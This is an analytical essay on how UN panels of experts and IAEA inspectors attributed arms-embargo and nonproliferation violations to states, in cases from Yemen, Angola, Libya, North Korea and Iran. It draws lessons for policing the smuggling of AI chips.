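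The panel ruled out the possibility that the Houthis had made the Riyadh missile by modifying missiles they already had. Yemen's army had owned at least 18 Scud-Bs and had bought 90 Hwasong-6s, the North Korean equivalent of the longer-range Scud-C, and two of its missile brigades had joined the Houthis in 2015. These missiles fly 600 kilometers at most. Someone had almost certainly extended that range by about 12 percent in 2016 by reducing weight, but the panel found that neither lighter parts nor a stronger engine could bring a Scud-C anywhere near 1,000 kilometers. The panel was also almost certain that the Houthis could not design and manufacture a new type of missile.

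The debris did resemble the Qiam-1, a missile that Iran designs and makes. A liquid-fueled missile carries its fuel and the oxidizer that burns it in separate tanks. The oxidizer tank was in front, the reverse of the Scud-C, and the panel knew this arrangement only from the Qiam-1 and the obsolete Scud-A. The tanks had nine valves instead of four, and nobody found any tail fins, which the Scud-C has and the Qiam-1 lacks.

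This missile had an aluminum body instead of the Qiam-1's steel one, and it flew farther than the Qiam-1's range of 750 to 800 kilometers. The panel inferred that the Qiam-1's own designers had made a lighter version. That is plausible, because such a change would take complex modeling and a lot of testing. But by this reasoning, the differences from the Qiam-1 counted against Iran as much as the similarities did.

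The markings were more direct evidence. Three of the housings for the missile's steering vanes had a cast logo that closely resembled one on the trade-fair stand of Shahid Bagheri Industries. A circuit board bore the letters SHIG, which the panel took to mean Shahid Hemat Industrial Group. Both companies are subsidiaries of the Iranian Aerospace Industries Organization, part of Iran's state defense industry.

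The panel first thought the logo belonged to the Shahid Bagheri Industrial Group, but Iran denied this in reply to a tracing request. The panel then sent a second request about Shahid Bagheri Industries and was still waiting for an answer when it reported. It treats the two names as separate organizations in one footnote and as the same organization in another. The confusion probably doesn't change the result, given how much else about the missile looked Iranian.

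### Dating the delivery

If Iran had shipped the missile in 2014, the shipment would not have violated an embargo imposed in April 2015. The panel had no shipping documents for the missile, so it dated the delivery by process of elimination.

The Qiam-1 missile entered service in Iran in 2010. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen thought it almost certain that Ali Abdullah Saleh, Yemen's president until February 2012, had not received any, because his relations with Iran were so poor. The panel found no evidence of a delivery under his successor. That left the weeks between 20 January 2015, when the Houthis took over the government, and 26 March 2015, when the Saudi-led bombing started. The panel reasoned that if the Houthis had received long-range missiles then, they would very likely have fired them in retaliation for the bombing. The first launch that could have involved such a missile came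 in October 2016 at the earliest.

The welding supported the same conclusion. The welds within each main section were of factory quality, but someone had joined the sections with crude welds and painted over them with a brush. The panel concluded that smugglers had brought the missile in as sections for Houthi engineers to assemble. The whole missile would have needed a crate about 12 meters long, while the largest section would fit in one of about 4 meters, which is much easier to get past a blockade. Before the bombing, there would have been little reason to ship the missile in sections.

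From this the panel concluded that the parts had almost certainly reached Yemen in violation of the embargo. The panel did not discuss deliveries in the 19 days between the start of the bombing and the start of the embargo. This is a small gap in its reasoning, because if the parts had arrived then, the Houthis probably would not have waited until late 2016 to use the missiles.

Sales records gave a firmer date for a Houthi attack drone called the Qasef-1. In November 2016, guards at a checkpoint near the Yemeni city of Ma'rib stopped a truck carrying parts for at least six of these drones. The Qasef-1 is virtually identical to the Ababil-T, made by a subsidiary of a state-owned Iranian company. The panel traced a small motor of the type that moves the drone's control surfaces from its South Korean manufacturer to a firm called Tehran Hobby, which received it in mid-2015. The motor therefore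 cannot have left Iran before then, and this date doesn't depend on assumptions about Houthi strategy. A chip trace would usually provide dates of this kind, so the monitoring body would probably have better evidence on timing than the panel had.

### Six days in December

The panel wrote to Iran on 9 and 12 December about the company logo. On 15 December, it informed Iran of its finding and asked again for any information about a transfer of the parts out of Iranian hands. It wrote separately about the drones on 19 December. The panel sent its report to the sanctions committee on 9 January 2018, and panel members visited Iran for further discussions from 15 to 17 January, before the committee considered the report on 23 January. Iran could respond before publication, and the panel attached Iran's response, but the main discussion took place after the panel had reached and delivered its conclusion.

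In a single sentence, the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen found that Iran had failed to take the necessary measures to prevent the supply of the missile components to the Houthis, because Iran had not provided information about any change of custody. Just before that, the panel wrote that it had no evidence of the identity of the supplier or any intermediary. So the panel argued from three premises: the parts were Iranian, they had arrived after the embargo, and Iran had not explained how they left its custody.

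This does not establish that Iran's government sent the missiles. The panel could not have attributed the shipments to Iran under the rules discussed earlier, because those rules require an identified actor and the panel had not identified one. It instead found that Iran had failed to prevent the supply, which did not require knowing who sent the missiles. Iran rejected the finding in a letter to the Security Council and the Secretary-General, according to Security Council Report's *S/2018/145*.

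### Did the panel show a lack of diligence?

In its findings, the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen treated the arrival of the missiles, together with Iran's failure to explain it, as proof that Iran's preventive measures had been inadequate. It did not name any reasonable measure that Iran had failed to take. Nor did it argue that Iran's export controls were weak, that the missile plants were unguarded, or that inspectors had ignored suspicious cargo at the ports. In effect, it read paragraph 14 as something close to an obligation of result, though a state could escape it by giving a good explanation.

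This is a weak argument in general. A government with strict controls can still be robbed, and if it doesn't know about the theft, it has nothing to tell the investigators. A government that denies having made the goods also cannot explain how they left its custody without admitting that it once had them.

For the missile, however, there is a stronger argument for the panel's conclusion, although the panel never set it out in this form. Iran already had a missile with a range of 1,300 kilometers, so the panel thought the lighter Qiam-1 was almost certainly not designed to fill a gap in Iran's own arsenal. It was presumably built for a customer. If officials approved the delivery, Iran supplied the missiles itself. If they did not, a state-run industry designed a new ballistic missile, built several and let them leave the country without the government stopping it, which is hard to imagine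 if the government was diligent. Either way Iran would have breached paragraph 14, so the panel did not need to know which it was. Iran might instead have lawfully sold the parts to another country that passed them on, but it could have shown this with a contract, and the question about custody gave it the chance to do so. The argument assumes that the panel identified the manufacturer correctly.

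The case of the storage tanks is much less convincing. In January 2017, coalition forces near Ma'rib seized a load of industrial equipment that included two tanks almost identical to those used for storing Scud oxidizer. The panel traced the components and found that Iranian firms had made two of them, a transformer and a circuit breaker. Companies in Iran had bought three more from abroad: an air hose, a pressure transmitter and a hydraulic unit. These are ordinary industrial goods that anybody might resell, and the buyers had no stated link to the government. Iran had not accounted for the parts, so the panel made the same finding as it had for the missile. But a private dealer could well have assembled the equipment and sold it without any official knowing.

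The panel could have made a better case that Iran lacked diligence. Saudi Arabia had complained to the Security Council about Iranian arms supplies in September 2016, and Iran had dismissed the complaint as "pure fabrications". By January 2017 the panel itself had documented boats that left Iranian ports carrying weapons. From then on Iran was on notice. The panel could have asked whether Iran had since done anything about it, such as inspecting boats at those ports or checking its missile companies' stocks. If Iran had done nothing, that would have been the kind of omission the International Court of Justice relied on in *Bosnia v. Serbia*.

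Iran's silence would have been weak evidence by itself. The panel sent 192 letters that year, and when it submitted its report, a quarter of its requests to governments were still unanswered, including requests to Australia, France and the United Kingdom. The panel noted that a request does not necessarily imply a violation, and it drew no conclusion about embargo violations from these other states' silence. Iran's case was different because there was physical evidence that the goods were Iranian.

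In the same report, the panel also found the United Arab Emirates in non-compliance, for a breach that was far easier to prove. The Emirates had information about the seizure of an explosive-laden boat and shared it with the United States and a private arms-research firm. But it did not give the panel unhindered access to the documents and sites, or send the sanctions committee the prompt report on the seizure that resolution 2216 requires. The panel could establish most of this from its own correspondence. It declined to make any finding about where the boat's technology came from because it had seen only pictures and other people's analysis. Withholding information was itself the Emirates' breach, whereas the panel used Iran's failure to provide information as evidence of a different and more serious breach.

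### From "probability" to "government stocks"

A year earlier the panel had not made a finding against Iran. In its *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2017), under a heading about the "probability" of large-scale supply from Iran, the panel wrote that it had not seen sufficient evidence to confirm any direct large-scale supply of arms by Iran's government.

The panel already had good evidence that weapons were leaving Iran. Foreign navies had stopped four fishing boats in 2015 and 2016, and the panel linked 2,064 of the weapons on board to Iranian manufacture or origin. Most of the phone calls to and from one boat involved a single Iranian number, and the panel called the evidence that the boats came from Iran "irrefutable". The evidence that anyone meant to send the weapons on to Yemen was much less firm. The three boats whose positions the panel could plot were on or near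 direct courses to Somalia. Tracing the weapons had not helped much either, because many were old, the manufacturing states kept export records for only 5 or 10 years, and some of the governments that had seized the boats would not let the panel examine the weapons.

The missile debris solved this problem, since nobody doubted that the Houthis had fired the missiles from Yemen. But the panel had also changed the claim it was trying to prove. In 2017 it had looked for evidence that Iran's government was supplying arms directly and on a large scale, while in 2018 it asked whether Iran had prevented the supply. It still couldn't name a supplier, so the evidence of direct supply would probably have failed the 2017 test again.

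In its *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2021), the UN panel wrote that a growing body of evidence suggested that "individuals or entities" in Iran were supplying the Houthis with significant volumes of weapons and components. This cautious wording could refer to a general, a state-owned arms company or a private smuggler. Elsewhere in the report, a table of the main threats to Yemen lists Iran itself as providing military support, without the same caution, so the report can be quoted both against Iran and in its defense.

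New seizures led to the change. Between November 2019 and June 2020, navies stopped boats carrying 191 containers for guided anti-tank missiles and 200 grenade launchers. The containers matched an Iranian model in color, material and markings, and the launchers appeared to be of an Iranian type. The best evidence, however, came from 35 optical weapon sights made in Belarus. The panel learned that they had gone to two entities in Iran between 2016 and 2018, with declarations that they were for the exclusive use of Iran's armed forces. The panel therefore had specific recipients and a promise about how the sights would be used.

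Iran replied that the anti-tank weapons did not match its products and that it did not export arms to Yemen. It said the sights were still in use with its armed forces. It also defended an Iranian company that imported German pressure transmitters, a type of part the panel had found in Houthi cruise missiles, saying the company was private and had violated nothing.

The *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2022) went further and said that the weapons on the boats came "likely from government stocks", without saying which government's. The US Navy had seized two more cargoes in February and May 2021, and the same man was aboard a boat in both incidents. Some of the weapons were in green plastic wrapping that the panel recognized from earlier seizures. Coordinates from a navigation device placed one boat near the Iranian port of Jask two days before its capture, though the panel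 could not verify them and warned that such data are not conclusive on their own. One of the two seizures was the fifth since 2018 to include sights that Belarus had exported to Iran. This time Belarus told the panel that Iran had supplied an end-user certificate reserving the sights for its defense ministry and armed forces logistics.

The May cargo also shows why knowing who made a weapon may do little to identify who supplied it. Besides weapons that looked Iranian, it contained thousands of assault rifles from a Chinese factory, older Soviet-made rifles and missiles, and a few Bulgarian machine guns. The panel inferred a common source from the recurring mix of weapons and the way they were packed, and nobody concluded that China, Russia and Bulgaria were jointly arming the Houthis.

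In this report, Iran made its most general objection, that "mere appearance or similarity in markings or technical characteristics" should not lead to conclusions about origin. The objection has some merit, because arms makers copy one another's designs, anyone can cast a logo, and the panel had itself encountered forgeries. ABB, a manufacturer of electric motors, told it that a motor bearing the ABB name in the storage-tank equipment was a fake. The objection would be a reasonable answer to a claim about one rifle scope, but it is weaker against a long series of seizures with the same features. It does not address the sights, because the finding about their origin did not depend on appearance. If Belarus and the panel had identified them correctly, the same sights could not be both on a smuggler's boat and in service with the Iranian army. Iran could have settled the matter by showing the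 panel the sights it still had.

In its 2024 report, the panel credited the Houthis' growth into a powerful military force to equipment, help and training from the Quds Force, the foreign operations arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, along with Lebanon's Hezbollah and Iraqi specialists. The panel now relied partly on testimony from military experts, Yemeni officials and people close to the Houthis, who told it that the movement could not have developed such weapons without foreign help. Naming the Quds Force matters more legally than any earlier change of wording, because the Revolutionary Guards are an organ of the Iranian state. If the panel was right, the supply is Iran's own act, and nobody needs to show that Iran failed to prevent it.

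Since then the Security Council has turned its attention toward commercial parts. The panel sent it another final report with its *Letter dated 15 October 2025 from the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025). The United Nations' *10044th Meeting (PM)* records that when the Council next voted on the Yemen sanctions, the US representative welcomed new requirements for the panel to report on flows of dual-use components, which have both civilian and military uses. On 12 November 2026 the Council renewed the sanctions again and moved to cut off supplies of these components (Kossaify, 2026, *UN Security Council unanimously agrees moves to halt Houthi drone and missile*).

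The panel has become cautious again in what it says about commercial parts. The Yemeni news agency وكالة خبر للأنباء, in *تقرير فريق الخبراء الأممي* (2026), describes a panel report that compares Yemen's imports of chemicals and electronic components in 2014 and 2024. The panel considered shifts in trade a useful sign of risk, but not conclusive proof of military use or of who had benefited. Customs categories often don't distinguish parts suited to missiles from other parts, and the parts travel in mixed commercial cargo.

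### Why the argument does not work for a chip

The panel knew from the beginning that the Houthis had fired the Riyadh missile, which had their Arabic name for it painted on the side. It still had to establish where the missile came from, and the tank layout, the valves and the logo were all evidence of that. A smuggled AI chip presents the opposite problem. Its serial number quickly identifies the maker, usually without dispute, but nothing the factory stamped on the chip helps identify who the smugglers were working for.

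Suppose a monitoring body applied the panel's reasoning to the hypothetical server from the earlier example, which came from the exporting state. Suppose also that the server reached the host state after the agreement took effect, and that the exporting state cannot explain how it left the reseller's warehouse. The body would find that the exporting state had failed to take the necessary measures. But that state permitted a lawful sale to a lawful buyer, and smugglers may have deceived it. It could well be the state that made the complaint.

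The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen did not reason this way about commercial parts from other countries. In 2022 it described turbine engines that it had found in surface-to-air missiles and that a Dutch company had exported to Hong Kong. The end-user certificates named an aircraft company that, according to China, had stopped operating in 2014. A different company had submitted the certificates, and its owner also owned the firm that received most of the engines. The Dutch export license had expressly prohibited resale. In another case, a person in China ordered a German engine through an online shopping site. A German company filled the order through a model-aircraft shop, and the engine ended up in a Houthi drone. The panel did not find the Netherlands or Germany in breach over these parts, but it urged export control and customs authorities to be particularly vigilant.

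These cases resemble chip smuggling far more than the missile case does, and the panel's traces ended much as the invented one did, with a shell company, a missing buyer and a letter that a government had not yet answered. They also show that the panel's finding against Iran depended on more than the three premises it stated. It also depended heavily on the apparent manufacturer belonging to the state under suspicion, and on ballistic missiles not being for sale to the public. By contrast, a private company makes AI chips in or for a country that usually wants to keep them from the final user, and distributors resell them to many customers.

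A monitoring body could instead ask the transit state about custody, since the records stop there. It would learn less from that state's silence than the panel did from Iran's, because a government should know where its own missile industry sends its products, while a trade ministry has no particular reason to know where a private reseller sends its servers unless the law makes resellers report it.

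The Belarusian sights are a better precedent. The panel had a declaration that specific goods would stay with a specific army, and it then found those goods on smugglers' boats. If a host or transit government had signed an end-user certificate for a batch of servers, and inspectors later found some of them in another country, they could trace the servers back to a government that had made a promise about them. That government would have to explain whether somebody had stolen the servers, sold them or forged the certificate. A certificate from a private cloud company would not have the same effect, because only the company would have made a promise.

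## How have panels judged other supplying, transit and receiving states?

An end-user certificate links a government to particular goods only if that government issued it. Investigators faced this problem with the Angolan rebel movement UNITA, which bought weapons in Eastern Europe for much of the 1990s using certificates that named African governments as the buyers.

The UN Security Council banned arms and fuel sales to UNITA in 1993, after UNITA refused to accept an election defeat and went back to war. The Council also banned the purchase of UNITA's diamonds in June 1998 and appointed ten investigators the following year. Their findings appeared in the UN Panel of Experts' *Report of the Panel of Experts on Violations of Security Council Sanctions* (2000), which diplomats call the Fowler report after the Canadian ambassador who chaired the sanctions committee.

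UNITA bought weapons through private brokers rather than directly from the countries that made them. The brokers used government certificates to make the purchases look legitimate. According to the panel, President Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire gave UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, Zairian certificates in exchange for diamonds and cash. Savimbi passed them to a broker through an aide known as Karriça. After Mobutu lost power in May 1997, President Gnassingbé Eyadéma of Togo became the main source of certificates. A former UNITA representative in Togo said that under an earlier arrangement, Togo normally kept 20 percent of the weapons it imported for UNITA or took its share in cash.

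If this account is right, attribution is simple, because a president is an organ of the state. The difficulty is proving that he issued the certificates.

The panel relied heavily on officers who had defected from UNITA. Before naming a political leader, it required direct evidence confirmed by at least two other credible sources. One witness, General Jacinto Bandua, had run UNITA's weapons procurement and said he had personally handed Eyadéma packets of diamonds. Togo answered at the UN Security Council's *4113th Meeting* (2000) that the defectors had joined the Angolan government's army and had an interest in repeating what others told them to say. It also asked for dates, since a gift of diamonds before June 1998 would not have broken the diamond ban. This objection is fair for part of the evidence, because one of the packets seems to have changed hands in about 1993. It does not apply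 to the later certificates, because the arms ban was already in force by then.

### Genuine and forged certificates

The UN followed up the Fowler report nine months later with the *Final Report of the Monitoring Mechanism on Angola Sanctions* (2000). Its investigators collected original signatures and seals in Togo and Burkina Faso and compared them with certificates that exporters had accepted in Bulgaria and Romania. All 18 Togolese certificates from Bulgaria were forgeries. Bulgarian companies had relied on nine of them to ship weapons worth about $14 million, including 100 anti-aircraft missiles and some 14 million cartridges. The earlier panel's witnesses had said that Eyadéma handed certificates to UNITA, so their account was at best incomplete.

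Togo was still implicated. It admitted that its army chief of staff, Colonel Assani Tidjani, had signed one genuine certificate in July 1997 and handed it to Karriça. The forgeries all bore Tidjani's signature and appeared from that month onward, so the Mechanism strongly believed that the forgers had copied the genuine certificate. Togo was also holding weapons meant for UNITA, which had arrived on three flights that summer. More than two years later, Togolese officials told investigators that they had not established where the weapons came from, because the available information was in Cyrillic.

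The UN Monitoring Mechanism on Angola Sanctions concluded that none of this could have happened without the "consent or complicity" of the authorities. Its evidence best supports the narrower finding that an army chief gave a rebel buyer one genuine government certificate for purchasing arms. That is an act of the state and very probably a breach of its duty to prevent such purchases. It does not show that he or anyone else in the government knew about the 18 forgeries. A monitoring body in the same position could base its finding on the genuine certificate and leave open whether the government knew about the forgeries.

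In Burkina Faso the results were reversed. The certificates Romania had accepted carried the name of Colonel Gilbert Diendéré, the chief of staff at the presidency. He denied signing them and the government called them forgeries, but forensic examiners found them authentic. Yet the Mechanism concluded only that somebody had diverted the weapons, and left their final destination for further investigation.

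The forged certificates for the Bulgarian weapons led to a harsher conclusion than the authentic ones for the Romanian weapons because the investigators had evidence about where the Bulgarian weapons went. UNITA had obtained a genuine Togolese certificate that never turned up at any supplier, and most of the 38 flights carrying the weapons headed for East and Central Africa, although the papers named Togo as the buyer. The investigators had no comparable evidence for the Romanian weapons. An authentic certificate shows that officials took part in a purchase, but if the rule prohibits only supplying a particular recipient, an investigator also has to show who received the goods.

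The Fowler panel had been bolder about Burkina Faso. It thought it "highly likely" that the authorities there had diverted legally purchased arms to UNITA, and it reported that they had twice refused to let it visit an airport where it suspected weapons were being moved between planes. Burkina Faso told the UN Security Council that it had asked the panel to come in January 2000, when the responsible officials would be available, that the panel came in December anyway, and that the government then offered a second visit. If so, the refusal is fairly weak evidence of guilt, since the panel could have accepted the offer to see whether the government kept its word.

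### What a seller could have checked

A country that accepts a forged certificate may also be at fault. The Fowler report called Bulgaria the most notable of the supplying countries that sold weapons with little or no regard for where they would end up. Bulgaria categorically rejected this, saying that Togo was under no embargo and that the Togolese certificates were genuine. The panel's chairman, Anders Möllander, told RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, that Bulgaria faced serious obstacles to joining the European Union because of its link to the violations.

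The forensic examination showed that Bulgaria was wrong about the certificates, but it also helped Bulgaria's defense. The follow-up investigators accepted that the Bulgarian authorities had believed the certificates were authentic. They also checked why six certificates bore the same date, which looked suspicious, and accepted the explanation that five different companies had been handling the sales.

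This was arguably too generous. A government that honestly believes a forged document may still have failed to use due diligence if it could easily have discovered the forgery. The UN Monitoring Mechanism on Angola Sanctions itself noticed that the certificates mixed French and English in the same text. It also found that such certificates were ordinary official letters whose only security features were a seal, a coat of arms and a signature. Bulgaria could have asked Togo's defense ministry whether it had ordered the weapons.

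Other exporters did check. In 1995 and 1996, brokers presented false Zambian certificates to several arms-producing countries. Ukraine stopped the sale. Russia became suspicious, investigated, and canceled an order for surface-to-air missiles. Bulgaria said it had also canceled a sale when it discovered the fraud, although the Fowler panel had unconfirmed information that the ammunition reached UNITA anyway. If Bulgaria discovered the Zambian forgery before the Togolese certificates arrived in 1997, it already knew that people were forging African certificates to buy arms and had a specific reason to verify them.

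Checking is harder when the goods have an innocent use, as AI chips do. In April 2012, North Korea paraded missiles through Pyongyang on six large trucks that looked Chinese. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog by weapons analysts, noted that the UN panel on North Korea published a picture of one of the trucks that year but did not name China as the source or conclude that a violation had occurred. The panel promised to look further, and its next annual report was the *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (2013).

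By then it had matched the vehicles to the WS51200 model. According to The Washington Times (2013), the fenders, exhaust systems, fuel tanks and tires were identical. Chinese officials told the UN that the manufacturer had sold the trucks as "lumber transporters" and that they could not carry missiles. An end-user document purported to show that North Korea's forestry ministry had bought them. Daily NK's *UN Accuses North Korea of Lumber Lies* identifies the buyer as a trading company affiliated with that ministry, puts the price at about $4.9 million, and reports that the Chinese state wholly owns the manufacturer.

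The case against North Korea, the receiving state, is about as strong as such a case can be, and it depends little on who arranged the sale. If the document is genuine, a North Korean ministry said the trucks were for timber, and the army then used them to carry missiles through the capital.

The evidence about China is much more ambiguous. NTI, a US nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, asked whether the export was an embarrassing mistake or a deliberate evasion of sanctions. A mistake seems plausible because a Chinese state aerospace group had publicly announced a sale of WS51200s to a foreign buyer in October 2010, for about $4.7 million, and a company that knew it was breaking sanctions would presumably have kept quiet. But the price was roughly $800,000 per truck, a lot for a poor country's forestry ministry to spend on trucks to move logs, and an alert export official would have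 asked why the ministry needed them.

As with the telephone company discussed earlier, state ownership of the manufacturer does not settle this. Official approval of the export, however, would be an act of the state. An investigator looking into China's responsibility would therefore want to see any export license file, to learn what officials knew about the buyer and what they asked.

The UN panel again found Chinese trucks under North Korean missiles at a parade in April 2017, according to Shephard Media's *UN reports on North Korea challenges*. These were Sinotruk Howos, which are much more ordinary than the earlier vehicles. China had been on notice for five years by then, but it is hard to see how any exporter could track every ordinary truck to its final owner. AI servers fall between the two kinds of vehicle. They have many civilian uses, but they are expensive and come from a small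 number of makers, so it is reasonable to expect checks on the buyers of large orders.

### Government purchases that end up elsewhere

When a certificate is forged, the named buyer may know nothing about the deal. An investigator's task is easier when a government really did buy the goods. Between July 2014 and November 2017, Conflict Armament Research examined weapons and ammunition that had belonged to the Islamic State group, and it published the results in *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017). Fenton-Harvey, writing in The New Arab, puts the count at 1,832 weapons and 40,984 rounds of ammunition.

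Some of the weapons came from European factories that had lawfully sold them to the United States and Saudi Arabia. AFP's *US, Saudi-bought arms from EU fell into IS hands* (2017) quotes the finding that the two governments passed them on without authorization, "apparently to Syrian opposition forces". Stocker (2017), in *Did ISIS kill Iraqis with weapons the US gave to Syrian fighters?*, reports that the American purchase agreements prohibited re-export. One guided anti-tank missile went from a European seller to the United States, then to a Syrian rebel group, and reached Islamic State fighters in Iraq within two months.

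As with the sights that Belarus exported to Iran, the sales record stops at a government buyer and the promise it made. Theft from a warehouse might explain a single missile, but it is a poor explanation for numerous items from the same two buyers, especially when both governments were known to support Syrian rebels.

Conflict Armament Research did not accuse the United States or Saudi Arabia of arming the Islamic State on purpose. The weapons went first to rebels, who might have lost them in battle, sold them or changed sides. Task & Purpose, a US military news site, quotes the report as comparing the supplies with what the Islamic State could have obtained "through battlefield capture alone". That comparison is about the policy's consequences and leaves open what officials in Washington and Riyadh expected.

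The buyers' promises to the countries that sold the weapons may also not have been binding under international law. If a clause against re-export is only a term in a commercial contract, the seller may have a claim under the law that governs the contract, but breaking the clause is not an internationally wrongful act. Suppose a ministry buys 500 AI servers for its universities and promises not to pass them on, and inspectors later find 40 of them in a foreign military laboratory. Even with perfect sales records, a finding against the state would depend on the kind of promise the ministry had made.

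### Military ships and aircraft

Libya had been under an arms embargo since 2011, but by 2019 foreign governments were supplying both sides of its civil war, so investigators often did not need to find a dealer. The two sides were the Government of National Accord in Tripoli and the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in the east. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) described violations by these supplying states as extensive and blatant, and added that their control of the whole supply chain made shipments harder to detect or stop.

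The panel treated every flight into Libya by a foreign military aircraft as a violation, whatever was on board, and listed flights by Turkish, Russian and Emirati military transport planes on this basis. This makes investigation much easier, because a photograph or flight record can establish the breach without a cargo inspection. Attribution is also easy, because an air force is a state organ.

The Cirkin case involved military protection for a private ship. The Cirkin was a Tanzanian-flagged cargo vessel owned by one Turkish company and operated by another. On 10 June 2020, a European Union naval force enforcing the embargo tried three times to inspect it. Three Turkish frigates intervened, and their crews said the ship was under their protection. It docked in the Libyan port of Misrata the next day and unloaded while the port was closed to all other commercial traffic. The panel found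 that it had delivered military vehicles and that its owner and operator had violated the embargo. Even if the cargo had remained unknown, the escort would still have been an act of the Turkish navy that could not plausibly be attributed to a shipping company. Smuggled chips are unlikely to have a naval escort, but an order to customs officers not to inspect a particular crate would also be a state act protecting private cargo.

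The panel also found a violation when a state had a good reason for moving the goods. In May 2020, the Tripoli government's forces captured an air defense system that the other side had been using, and the United States later flew it out of the country under a program for studying foreign weapons. The embargo also covered exports from Libya. The panel gave the United States a chance to respond and made its finding after receiving an answer with no relevant information.

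The panel's lists of deliveries have a column for the party responsible, but some entries are blank. The examples below come from those lists and the accompanying text.

| Item in Libya | What the panel reported | Party listed as responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Krusik 120 mm mortar bomb | The manufacturer confirmed supplying the United Arab Emirates | United Arab Emirates |
| MiG-29A and Su-24 combat aircraft | The private military company Wagner operated them | Russia |
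| Tigr-M armored vehicle | It was linked to Wagner | A Russian private military company |
| Misagh-2 anti-aircraft missile | Iranian manufacture | Turkey, with the note "highly probable" |
| Dehleyvah anti-tank missile | Iranian manufacture | None |
| 120 mm high-explosive mortar bombs | Bulgarian manufacture, with known lot numbers | None |

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya said it was not suggesting that the country of manufacture was always involved. The finding against Iran over the Houthis' missiles was different, even though both embargoes require states to take the necessary measures to prevent direct or indirect supply. The Libya panel could have argued that Iran had failed to stop an Iranian missile from reaching Tripoli, but it did not. Its approach is probably better for a weapon that an army can buy and pass on. However, the difference shows that two panels can interpret nearly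 the same words quite differently, and a government accused under an AI agreement would be sure to quote the more lenient interpretation.

In its entries on Wagner, the panel decided responsibility item by item. It held Russia responsible for supplying combat aircraft that Wagner flew, presumably because a company could not get a fleet of fighter jets from a private dealer. For the armored vehicle, it named only the company. It also noted that flights by Russian military aircraft peaked around the times Wagner was reportedly arriving, but it did not conclude that everything Wagner did was an act of the Russian state. This is close to how the International Court of Justice reasons about control, although the panel did not present it as a legal test.

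The panel was just as careful with the United Arab Emirates, which it blamed for many deliveries. In 2019, three companies based there organized a private military operation to help Haftar. The panel found that the companies and the people running them had violated the embargo, but it did not hold the Emirates responsible for the operation. It complained that the Emirates could have helped its investigation a great deal and had not answered any of its questions. Apparently, the companies' location and the government's silence were not enough to hold the state responsible, even given its record of deliveries.

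### States that did not stop the trade

A smuggling route through a country is weak evidence that its government is involved, as the Angola investigation shows. Several of UNITA's suppliers were based in South Africa. Planes left an airport near Johannesburg, declared Zambia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo as their destination, and then turned toward rebel territory. More smuggling may well have gone through South Africa than through Togo. Yet the UN Panel of Experts on Angola concluded that the South African government neither supported nor took part in the diamond and other deals made there.

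The difference was that witnesses placed Togo's president in the transactions, whereas in South Africa they described private dealers. South Africa had also given the panel an account of its own conduct. It had put UNITA officials on a watchlist, answered a specific allegation about the sale of an anti-aircraft gun, and said that its measures had driven some of the dealers to other countries. This last claim is at least evidence that the government had acted, though it could also be read as an admission that it had moved the problem elsewhere.

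The panel found significant complicity by Zambian nationals in smuggling fuel to UNITA, but said it could not tell with certainty whether officials had supported them. Namibia did not answer a request for information about suspected UNITA agents on its territory. The panel regretted this but still wrote that UNITA's people were operating there without the government's knowledge.

Belgium is the best example of a state faulted for carelessness. Antwerp handled nearly 80 percent of the world's trade in rough diamonds, and UNITA's stones were easy to sell there. Nobody accused the Belgian government of dealing with the rebels, but the panel found that Belgium had no effective system for identifying where imported diamonds came from and made no effective effort to monitor suspicious dealers, and that a diamond task force set up in 1999 had never met. It made these criticisms while acknowledging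 that diamonds are easy to smuggle and that mixed parcels are hard to identify. A wealthy host state with a large market for used AI servers, no register and an inspection office that had never carried out an inspection would be open to the same criticism.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya made a similar finding about transit states, with a clearer starting date. It found that Egypt, Jordan, Syria, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates had failed to inspect suspicious ships and aircraft bound for Libya. It reasoned that its own letters to these governments, along with extensive press coverage, had given them reasonable grounds to inspect. It did not have to prove that any of them knew what a particular ship or aircraft was carrying. This is a better argument about diligence than the Yemen panel made against Iran, because the Libya panel identified both a warning and a measure that the state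 could have taken afterward.

Its weak point is the rule, because by the panel's own account the Security Council had "urged" states to inspect such cargo. A government could reply that declining to do so breached no obligation. The panel also complained that Jordan, Turkey and the Emirates had repeatedly failed to supply the information it asked for, but that complaint concerned a separate provision on cooperating with its investigation.

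## How have inspectors told a government programme from a rogue network?

A government that cannot deny where goods came from can still say that somebody acted without its knowledge. Pakistan said this about the scientist who sold its uranium enrichment technology abroad. Syria said that its enemies had staged chemical attacks to blame its army. Inspectors could not confirm or refute Pakistan's explanation, but they found much evidence that Syria's could not account for.

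### Uranium on imported parts

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, which separates the lighter isotope, uranium-235, from the rest. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to a few percent, while bombs usually need about 90 percent. In 2003, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, found microscopic uranium particles at Iranian centrifuge sites. Some were highly enriched, and Iran had declared no such material. According to the IAEA, Iran said it had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2 percent with centrifuges, and that the particles had arrived on imported centrifuge parts.

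The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Criticizes Iran Cooperation* mentions less innocent possibilities, including undisclosed experiments and hidden nuclear material, either imported or made in Iran. But inspectors could check Iran's explanation. If the uranium had come in on the parts, similar parts still in the supplier's country should carry similar uranium.

The supplier was Pakistan. Inspectors took samples at several places there and also wanted old centrifuge parts to test. In March 2005 President Pervez Musharraf said his government had not yet decided whether to provide any. The IAEA received the parts on 21 May. Goldschmidt (2005), the agency's head of safeguards, said they came from "another Member State", and an IAEA spokesman confirmed that this was Pakistan, according to Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Receives Pakistani Centrifuge Components, Uranium Samples* (2005). That August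 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn quoted a Western diplomat as saying the IAEA had concluded that the highly enriched uranium "appears to emanate from Pakistan".

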